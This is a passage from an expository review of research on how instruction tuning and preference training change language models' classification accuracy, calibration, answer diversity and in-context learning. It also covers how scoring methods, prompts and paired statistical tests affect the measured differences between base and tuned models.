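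The formula describes only the end point of perfect training, in which the probabilities for each prompt can change independently. Real training usually stops earlier. It also adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so it can change the model's answers to prompts that never appeared in the training data.

### Knowledge lost or no longer expressed

Tuning could lower accuracy by changing shared parameters in ways that make a model forget what it learned in its original training. The score could also fall if the model still has the knowledge but fails to use it, because tuning has adapted it to a different kind of text. In that case, a little further training on ordinary text should restore the score without teaching the model anything new.

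Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tested this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They tuned the base models on chatbot-style data for ten passes and saved a copy after each. They then tried to restore every copy by training it once on about 40,000 passages of web text, which had roughly as many tokens as the tuning data. To avoid teaching new facts, they chose passages that the original Llama already predicted well and had therefore probably been trained on.

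After restoration, the models predicted other web text as well as the base model did. Zhang and colleagues then compared the base, tuned and restored models on MMLU and ARC, neither of which is a classification task. Most of the tuned models scored below the base model. Restoring copies from early in the tuning raised their scores above the base model's. Copies from late in the tuning also improved when restored, but still scored clearly below the base model. Zhang and colleagues call the loss in the early copies "pseudo forgetting" and the loss in the late copies "actual forgetting".

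The early results are good evidence that a tuned model can score worse without having lost the underlying knowledge. However, the comparison did not include a base model trained on the same extra web text, so the text itself may have contributed to the scores above the original level. The late results are harder to interpret because every copy received the same amount of restoration, whether it had gone through one pass of tuning or ten, and a longer restoration might have recovered more. The differences were also modest, with nearly all the smaller model's MMLU scores between about 41% and 47%.

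Zhang and colleagues also looked at how the models' probabilities changed during tuning. The models quickly learned to put most of their probability on the permitted answers. Their answers then kept changing and became more confident, and by the late stage the models were memorising the tuning data. Fu and colleagues similarly found that models near the end of tuning were mostly learning quirks of the dataset.

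Whether tuning damages knowledge may also depend on how freely the parameters can change. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared training all of a model's parameters with LoRA, which trains only a small added set. They had each tuned model write a reply, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token in the same place. Suppose a tuned model answers a question about France with "Certainly! The capital is Paris." and the base model would have ranked "Certainly" fortieth but every later token first. The tuning would then have changed how the reply starts but not the information in it.

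The LoRA models roughly followed this pattern. Their token choices differed from the base model's mainly in the first 5% of each sentence's tokens, and more tuning data hardly increased the difference. The fully tuned models differed much more, and throughout their sentences. They also made more factual mistakes, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the wrong words often came from tuning examples about similar subjects. LoRA tuning with 1,000 examples produced better replies than full tuning with 326,000.

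Human experts and GPT-4 judged these replies to open-ended requests. Ghosh and colleagues avoided multiple-choice tests, which they considered unreliable, and did not test classification. They trained all models with a learning rate of 0.00005, and a lower rate might have narrowed the gap between full tuning and LoRA.

Commercial tuning does not seem to inevitably cause severe forgetting. OpenAI found that the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams it tested, and concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. Gains on some exams could have offset losses on others, but a large general loss of knowledge would have lowered the average.

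PPO-ptx is the closest thing to a restoration experiment for classification. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text into preference training, the accuracy losses on SST at the two smaller model sizes almost disappeared. This fits the idea that training only on new material weakens older abilities. However, the text was included from the start, so the result can't show whether the plain PPO models had lost the ability to classify film reviews or had only stopped using it. Mixing a tuned model's parameters with its base model's also raises scores on many tasks, but it leaves the same question open. Refusals are a simpler case, because a model that refuses to label a text may still be able to label it correctly.

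Forgetting probably lowers accuracy more on some classification tasks than on others. A model can learn to distinguish praise from complaint from an enormous number of texts, while recognising misinformation may depend on remembering a single fact. None of these studies tested whether forgetting affects the two kinds of task differently.

### Learning from the examples in a prompt

Ye and colleagues suggested that alignment had weakened in-context learning in OpenAI's newer models, but they could not separate its effect from those of other differences between the models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly on seven classification datasets, with tasks that included classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They normally put 16 solved examples per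 label in each prompt and used 100 test items per dataset.

A model can use labelled examples in two ways. It can recognise a familiar task, such as sentiment analysis, and rely on what it already knows about words like "positive", or it can work out from the examples which texts get which label. Both methods usually give the same answer, so Jerry Wei and colleagues changed the labels to tell the two apart.

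In one experiment, the researchers swapped the two labels in a growing share of the examples. With all the labels swapped, a prompt about film reviews would contain 16 favourable reviews labelled "negative" and 16 unfavourable ones labelled "positive", followed by a new review. If the new review is favourable, a model that follows the examples answers "negative", and a model that relies on the usual meaning of the words answers "positive". They scored the answers against the original labels, so a score near 0% means the model followed the swapped examples almost perfectly, while guessing would score 50%.

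Swapping the labels in the examples mostly did not change small models' answers. Accuracy for the base versions of GPT-3, including the largest, fell no lower than about chance. Accuracy for text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with all the labels swapped, so its answers usually matched the swapped labels.

Jerry Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM base models, which had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. With all the labels swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model did worse than guessing. At every size and on every dataset in this test, the tuned model followed the swapped labels less often than its base model did.

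This is direct evidence from matched pairs that instruction tuning can change how a model uses examples in a classification task, but it does not show lower accuracy in normal use. Few people want a favourable review labelled "negative", and a model that sticks to the usual meaning of a label will cope better if some of the examples are labelled wrongly. Sticking to the usual meaning would lower accuracy where a researcher gives a familiar word an unusual definition. For example, a study of news coverage might count an article as "relevant" only if it mentions a particular court case, and a tuned model might keep using a broader meaning despite the examples.

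Some kinds of instruction tuning leave a model able to follow swapped labels. OpenAI also used supervised tuning to make text-davinci-002, which followed the swapped labels more closely than any PaLM model. Flan-PaLM's tuning data consisted largely of existing language tasks with meaningful labels, which may have taught it to rely on those meanings. Tuning is not the only cause, since small base models also rely on label meanings. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse at learning swapped labels than normal ones.

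In the other experiment, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. The labels' usual meanings could no longer help or interfere, so the model had to learn the rule from the examples. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on average, which suggests that instruction tuning did not weaken this kind of learning. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

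The same tuned model scored 28 points above its base on SST-2 but 23 points below it on SUBJ, in which the model decides whether a sentence is subjective or objective. With 100 items per dataset, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14 points, so the loss on SUBJ is probably real. With only one example per label, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets. The researchers suspect that it was not using "foo" and "bar", because even a random choice between the two would have scored about 50%.

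These results count against the claim that tuning generally weakens learning from examples. Instruction tuning strengthened both ways of using examples, but especially reliance on familiar meanings. The experiment did not compare matched models before and after preference training, so it doesn't show what RLHF does to in-context learning.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, tried to use further training to make models rely more on the examples in a prompt. They took 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with symbols drawn at random from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. A training prompt might label favourable reviews "7412" and unfavourable ones "apple". The model could complete the prompt only by working out the rule from the examples, because the symbols kept changing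 and it could not memorise what they stood for.

They then tested Flan-PaLM on eleven classification datasets that neither round of tuning had used. The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after symbol tuning, with four examples per label in the prompt. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Normal labels, with instructions | Normal labels, no instructions | Unrelated labels, with instructions | Unrelated labels, no instructions |
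|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Symbol tuning helped most when the labels were unrelated to the task, with gains of 5.5 to 15.8 points. With normal labels, the two larger models gained about one or two points, and the smallest lost six or seven. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the small model overfitted to the new data and that this overrode some of what it had learned earlier. Variety in the training data also mattered, as accuracy with normal labels fell when they used only one or two datasets for symbol tuning.

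A repeat of the swapped-label test used the datasets with two labels and counted the swapped label as correct. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy by 26.5 points for the smallest model, 33.7 for the middle one and 34.0 for the largest. This brought the models roughly back to the level of the PaLM base models or above it, but their average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing.

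Symbol tuning therefore recovers much of the lost accuracy in the artificial tests but makes little difference in the ordinary ones. If Flan-PaLM were losing a lot of accuracy on normal labels because it used examples poorly, symbol tuning should have produced a larger gain there, since it greatly improves the use of examples. This is a reason to doubt that poor use of examples explains large losses in everyday classification, at least for models tuned in the same way as Flan-PaLM.

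### Overconfident and uniform answers

Tuning also affects how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. OpenAI found that the base GPT-4 model was highly calibrated on some of MMLU's exam questions, but the tuned model's calibration was significantly worse. On a different set of exam questions, as noted above, the two versions were equally accurate on average.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why base models tend to be well calibrated. Training to predict text penalises a model for misplaced confidence. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of two-way questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average prediction loss is

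−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 0.6, the loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model will already have made such improvements during training if they were easy to learn. Supervised instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss, so it need not disturb calibration on material like its training data. Training to maximise a reward may not preserve calibration, because the model may get a higher reward by always giving the most likely answer than by giving each answer as often as it is right.

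One study tested calibration on trivia and mathematics questions, in over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. It drew 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same answer, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models of all sizes were almost always well calibrated when they answered directly, while tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with supervised tuning were both better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the four training methods it compared.

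Zhu and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, that supervised tuning caused most of the damage, but they applied reinforcement learning only to a model that was already overconfident. How much damage each stage causes probably depends on the method and the data.

Calibration also differs greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar level of confidence.

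Calibration can get worse without changing which label the model ranks first. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.40, so that the odds are 1.5 to 1. If tuning triples the logarithm of the odds, they become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and the probability of "positive" rises to 0.77, but the model's answer is still "positive". Multiplying the log odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign, so a model that becomes overconfident in this way keeps the same accuracy. A reward that favours one label can change the answer, because it adds a fixed amount to the log odds, which can change their sign.

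For the same reason, calibration can sometimes be repaired after tuning. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses an untuned model as a guide for correcting a tuned model's confidence. The method reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned with supervised training and DPO, this error fell from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions.

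Overconfidence can even raise measured accuracy if the researcher draws the label at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a base model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.7 on every item, and that label is right 70% of the time. A random draw will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If tuning raises the probability to 0.95 without changing the preferred label, accuracy rises to 68%. Always taking the more probable label gives 70% for both models.

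A related effect is that tuned models tend to give the same answer every time, which Liu (2026) calls response homogenization in *The Alignment Tax*. The tax in the title is a loss of variety in a model's answers, not a loss of accuracy. Liu asked models each TruthfulQA question ten times and grouped replies by overlap in wording. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten similar replies to 1.0% of the questions, and the tuned version did so for 28.5%.

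Liu tested the Mistral family at each stage of training to see which stage was responsible. The share of questions with ten similar replies was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised tuning and 4.0% after DPO. The average entropy of the next token, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell from 1.175 to 1.055 and then to 0.776. The overall drop is equivalent to going from about 3.2 equally likely tokens to about 2.2.

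Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause. But the changes in this family were much smaller than the difference between the two Qwen models. The share was also only 0.5% for Tulu-3, a Llama model that had also gone through DPO. The effect therefore depends strongly on how developers tune a model. Grouping replies by wording may also exaggerate the contrast with base models, whose replies often ramble and so share fewer words even when they give the same answer.

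Homogenization weakens methods that ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning sign. If all ten replies agree, the method gives no warning, even when the answer is wrong. On such questions, token entropy still separated right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly better than chance (a score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance). In classification, a researcher who sends items to a human whenever repeated labels disagree would catch fewer mistakes with a more uniform model, even if its accuracy had not changed.

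Narrower output could lower accuracy if it makes all the competing labels so improbable that their order depends on noise. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem with gendered words. This would change the ranking of the labels as well as the model's confidence, but the experiments on calibration and homogenization did not test for it in classification.

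## How scoring and reporting affect the measured loss

The same pair of models can show a loss or a gain depending on how researchers score the answers. Suppose a base model gets 82 of 100 film reviews right by label scoring. The tuned version writes its answers and gets 88 right, but the scoring program accepts only a bare label, so it marks 10 of the correct replies, such as "I'd say the critic disliked it", as wrong. The recorded score is 78, so tuning seems to have lowered accuracy by four points when it raised it by six. If the researchers drop the 10 unreadable replies instead, the tuned model scores 78 out of 90, or 86.7%.

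### Reading written replies

Real tests can produce much larger distortions. Ye and colleagues tested OpenAI models on SQuAD 1.1, a reading test. With no examples in the prompt, 27.9% of gpt-3.5-turbo's answers exactly matched the reference answer, compared with 78.4% for the untuned code-davinci-002. Ye and colleagues note that gpt-3.5-turbo often gave the right answer within a full sentence, which doesn't count as an exact match. When they scored the answers by word overlap instead, the gap shrank from 50 points to 28 (83.6 versus 55.3). With three examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo gave shorter answers and its exact-match score rose to 63.6%.

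In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how the method of extracting answers from replies affected accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. One method used a program that accepted only the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a number. The other used a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the answer in each reply. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Language model as reader | Difference (points) |
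|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8 | 69.3 | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 10.4 | 52.4 | 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7 | 75.5 | 31.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4 | 85.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 55.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5 | 86.0 | 3.5 |

Gemini scores 21 points below Llama when the program that extracts answers looks for a fixed phrase, and almost 14 points above it when a better program is used. All six models are tuned, but a base model that copies the format of the examples in its prompt would probably lose fewer points under a strict program, which would make its tuned version look worse by comparison.

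A language model also makes mistakes when reading replies, so researchers need to check its readings against people's. *My Answer is C*, the study cited earlier for its refusal rates, did this for replies to opinion surveys. Searching for the text of the options identified the chosen answer in only 55% of replies, while a model trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled replies was right 99% of the time.

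### The first token and the written answer

Label scoring doesn't need a program to read the model's written answer, but it can underrate tuned models for a different reason. *My Answer is C* compared the answers that six tuned models wrote with the option letter that was most probable as each model's first token. It used exam questions from MMLU, so these are not classification results.

| Model | Answers that differ (%) | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
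|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Every model scored 0.4 to 7.4 points lower when its answer was taken from the first-token probabilities of A, B, C and D. One reason is that a tuned model may begin its reply with a word such as "Sure", in which case those probabilities describe a reply it was unlikely to write. If a study used this method and found that a Llama 2 chat model was six points less accurate than its base model, the scoring alone might explain the gap.

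More recent models can put even more of their probability on one opening token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on mathematics questions, the tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. When the researchers forced it to begin with a less likely token, it solved about as many problems. If the probabilities were similar in a classification test and the most likely first token was not a label, the labels would share at most the remaining 0.005, the same problem Bai and colleagues had with gendered words.

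The written answer does not always give the higher score. Llama-2-7b-chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero, although the first-token method still extracted a choice. On a hate-speech task, label scoring might similarly show that a model can tell the labels apart when users would get only refusals. The two methods measure different things, and a study can report both.

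Written answers also seem to depend less on the details of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that they changed less than first-token choices when the researchers altered the questions, except with Mistral, whose written answers and first-token choices usually agreed.

### Forced output formats

Researchers can avoid unreadable replies by restricting what the model may write. Tam and colleagues tested this on four classification tasks using JSON, a computer-readable format with named fields. In "JSON mode", software blocks any token that would break the format. In DDXPlus, the model chooses among 49 diagnoses, and in MultiFin it chooses among five financial topics. The other two tasks are judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and classifying stereotypes. The next table compares accuracy, in per cent, with free text and with JSON mode.

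| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, free | GPT-3.5 Turbo, JSON | Gemini 1.5 Flash, free | Gemini 1.5 Flash, JSON | Llama 3 8B, free | Llama 3 8B, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 44.1 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 84.9 | 12.0 | 22.6 |
| MultiFin | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 60.3 | 54.8 |
| Sports | 67.2 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 69.5 | 72.1 |
| Stereotypes | 72.7 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 74.6 |

JSON mode raised accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons, and Gemini's score on DDXPlus more than doubled. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helps by narrowing the possible answers. But on a puzzle that required joining the last letters of several words, JSON mode lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 56.7% to 1.8%, because every reply filled in the answer field before the reasoning field and so the model didn't work through the problem before answering.

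The results are relevant to studies that use different methods to test base and tuned models, although none of the models here was a base model. Label scoring is a forced format because it considers only the permitted labels. A study that uses it for the base model but lets the tuned model write freely may therefore give the base model an advantage on classification.

Asking for a format without enforcing it can sharply lower measured accuracy, because the scoring program may be unable to read the replies. When Tam and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku for DDXPlus diagnoses in YAML, another structured format, their program could not read 86.7% of the replies, and accuracy was 6.9%. If unreadable replies counted as wrong, about 52% of the readable ones were right. That is about the same as the 52.0% the model scored when they asked for JSON, so it probably diagnosed equally well in both tests.

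### Prompts for base and tuned models

Tuned models learned to answer inside a chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the reply, and base models did not. Giving both models the same prompt may therefore handicap one of them, while giving each its usual prompt adds a second difference between them. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), which gave questionnaires to 206 open-weight models, restricted base models to permitted answers and questioned tuned models through their chat templates. It acknowledges that its comparisons of base and tuned models therefore measure the effects of tuning and the change of format together.

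In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six base models and their tuned versions the same plain prompt. The main task was to label German texts as written by a person or by an AI. Laubrock scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to each label, averaged over both orders of the labels. The main comparisons exclude any test in which the two labels together received less than 30% of the model's probability.

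The measure was d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from research on human perception:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score for "AI" than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts it into units of the normal distribution. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a d′ of 0. Unlike accuracy, d′ does not change if a model only becomes more inclined to answer "AI". A similar shift in GPT-4's answers complicated the prime-number test.

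Tuning lowered d′ by an average of 0.34. For a model that started at 0, this would mean the AI text received the higher score in 40.5% of pairs instead of 50%. Because the prompts were identical, this is fairly direct evidence that tuning can make models worse at a classification task. But simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states still separated the texts well, so the information was available even when the models' answers did not reflect it. Tuning corrected poor answers from several base models on another task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true.

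The same prompt can still affect a base model and its tuned version differently. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt that gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. Changing from the lower figure to the higher should multiply the odds of the answer "AI" by 16. The odds changed by a smaller factor in base models and by a larger one in most tuned models. Mentioning how common each label is could therefore change the measured gap between the two models.

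Solved examples have an even larger effect, as the earlier results on QQP showed. They can also bias the answer. In *My Answer is C*, one prompt included a sample question that ended with "Answer: C". With that prompt, the first-token method gave C as Llama-2-70b-chat's choice on the opinion surveys about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start its answer with a single letter. Researchers can reduce such effects by varying the examples. Laubrock, for instance, used four sets and alternated the last label.

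Prompt wording also affects measured accuracy. Tam and colleagues used nine versions of each prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's free-text accuracy on the sports task had a standard deviation of 27 points across them. Many studies deal with this by reporting results only for the best prompts or formats, as İrsoy and colleagues and Ye and colleagues did.

Reporting each model's best score across prompt formats favours the model whose scores vary more. If a base model scores 70, 75 and 86 with three formats and its tuned version scores 82, 83 and 84, the tuned model leads by six points on average but trails by two on best score. The best score is relevant to someone who can try several formats on labelled examples, but the average is a better guide for someone who will write only one prompt.

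### Counting the answers that changed

Overall accuracy does not show how many individual answers changed. A model that gets 80 of 100 items right before and after tuning may have kept the same 80, or it may have lost 15 and gained 15 others. In the second case, the change matters if the 15 lost items include all the texts about one subject.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these changes for nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sets of questions. They define

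lost = share of items right before training and wrong after it

gained = share of items wrong before training and right after it

The change in accuracy is the gained share minus the lost share.

On multiple-choice questions, some answers change through luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among k options. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy a is right by luck on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the items. To estimate how many items the model loses by luck, they multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

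lost by luck = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The formula for items gained by luck gives the same number. They subtract it from both the lost and the gained share and replace any negative result with zero. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and the model gains no items. The estimate for luck is 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2%, so the corrected loss is 8% instead of 10%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.)

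The correction probably removes too little of the loss caused by luck. It assumes that a lucky guess before training is unrelated to a wrong answer afterwards, but the same items are likely to be hard for the model both times. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of the items before and after training, and each time guesses at random among four options on the rest. It scores 70% both times, but 7.5% of the items change from right to wrong purely by luck. The formula subtracts only 3%, so the other 4.5% would look like forgetting. As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran the tests at least three times and counted changes on which two runs agreed. The overall patterns were similar, but the exact percentages remain uncertain.

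The table shows corrected results for instruction tuning, as percentages of all items in each group.

| Model | All, lost | All, gained | Culture, lost | Culture, gained | Mathematics, lost | Mathematics, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 17.8 |
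| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |

For Qwen2.5 14B, the gains exceeded the losses by less than one point, yet about 17% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of the questions test knowledge or reasoning, but the culture group is partly classification, since it combines film recommendations with judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. All five models lost more than they gained in this group, and Llama 3.1 lost over six times as much as it gained.

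The prompts may account for some of these changes. The base models' prompts included solved examples, while the tuned models' prompts had no examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The examples could have helped the base models with the culture tasks. But only the tuned models wrote out their reasoning on MMLU's mathematics questions, which would exaggerate the gains from tuning.

Harmon and colleagues found direct evidence that prompts can make a model appear to have forgotten things. When they tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a base model with extra training on programming, using a chat prompt without examples, it seemed to have forgotten a great deal, partly because it often buried its answers in program code. The losses were much smaller when the prompt included solved examples. The researchers also replaced their pattern-matching program with a language model that read the replies.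 The general trends stayed the same, but a mathematics model that had stood out for its heavy losses stood out less.

They also found that averaging a model's parameters from before and after training did not reliably prevent losses, unlike in the studies by Lin and colleagues and by İrsoy and colleagues. The size of the parameter change may explain the difference. Training had changed Qwen2.5-Coder's parameters by 87% of their original size, and averaging made that model worse. In a case where averaging helped slightly, the change was only 1.8%.

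### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

When both models answer the same items, the usual significance test is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the items on which both models were right or both were wrong, because these say nothing about which model is better. If tuning made no difference, each remaining item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With b items lost and c gained, the test calculates

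χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Suppose tuning lowers the number of correct answers from 800 to 780 out of 1,000. If 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, McNemar's test gives χ² = 20² / 40 = 10, which is strong evidence of a loss. If 110 changed from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, χ² is 20² / 200 = 2, which chance could easily produce. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the 2-point loss in the first case would be missed. Published accuracies alone are not enough for McNemar's test, because they are the same in both cases.

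When few items change, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, treating each changed item as a coin toss. Suppose the tuned model in the opening example really lost 3 items and gained 9, moving from 82 to 88. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so even the true gain is weak evidence. If nine of the ten unreadable replies were to items that the base model got right, the recorded results would be 12 items lost and 8 gained, which is even less conclusive. Reading the replies to those 12 items would show that nine were correct.

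Laubrock used a paired bootstrap instead of McNemar's test, which assumes that the items are independent. Many of the texts were not independent, because several could derive from one original. The bootstrap repeatedly draws whole groups of related texts at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the two models each time. The spread of these differences shows how uncertain the result is.

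Laubrock also used the Holm method to correct for testing many pairs of scores. With 18 comparisons and no real effects, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance. The Holm method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, the next smallest below 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

None of these tests can correct a biased comparison. If the program that reads the replies rejects correct ones, adding more items will only make the false loss in accuracy look more certain.

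### What developers disclose

The InstructGPT paper is unusually informative about classification because its appendix includes scores from before and after tuning. But it gives no item-by-item results, so readers cannot run a paired test.

The GPT-4 report has one table of scores before and after RLHF, covering the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. OpenAI emphasises the averages, 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the tuned one. However, the tuned model scored lower on 15 of the exams and higher on 13. Its score fell from 90.0% to 76.7% in microeconomics, a difference of only four answers out of 30, and rose from 58.3% to 71.7% in chemistry, a difference of eight out of 60.

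The average also depends on how much weight each exam gets. OpenAI weighted all 28 exams equally, although one had 25 questions and another had 1,080. Weighting every question equally, using question counts from another table in the same report, reverses the result and puts the base model ahead by about 0.2 points. Both differences are too small to matter.

The report also notes that its scores on academic benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag come from the base model, so they do not measure the tuned model's accuracy. OpenAI considered it difficult to compare the models fairly on written exam answers because its method probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

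Some recent open-weight releases include more information. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers' report on an open model family from Switzerland, gives separate scores for successive steps of tuning, but it mainly compares finished models. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version improved on its predecessor in every reported test except TruthfulQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Like comparisons between OpenAI's successive models, this comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

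Released models are more useful than reported scores because outsiders can run any classification test on them. The developers of Apertus 1.5, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 released the base model and a version from each stage of tuning. Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgments to supervised tuning in two of these families. The OLMo 2 developers also published their tuning data, so Laubrock could search all 939,344 conversations for examples of the tasks in the test.

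*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that closed models come without a base model for comparison, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of tuning from other differences between models. Outsiders also cannot tell which stage of tuning caused a change.

In Laubrock's pilot test, four commercial models had to label chat messages as human or AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI, and GPT-5.4 at most 7%. Yet Claude's confidence ratings ranked an AI message above a human one in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt. Claude could apparently tell many of the messages apart but nearly always answered "human". Tuning may have caused this tendency, but nobody outside Anthropic can check without access to the base model.

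Developers could answer such questions without releasing a base model, by publishing its scores and item-by-item results next to those of the tuned model.

### What a fair comparison should report

A study that claims tuning raised or lowered classification accuracy should report at least the following:

- Which base model and which tuned version it compared, and what tuning came between them. If the two are not a matched pair, the study should say so.
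- The full prompts, including any chat template, with results for an identical prompt as well as for each model's usual one.
- Results with and without solved examples.
- How it obtained the labels, preferably with both label scoring and written replies for the tuned model. It should give the share of replies that were unreadable or refusals, and the total probability that each model gave to the permitted labels.
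- How many prompts and formats it tried, with the average score as well as the best.
- Accuracy for each label separately.
- The number of items, how many the tuned model lost and gained, and the result of a paired test. Publishing every answer would let others repeat the calculation with a different scoring rule.
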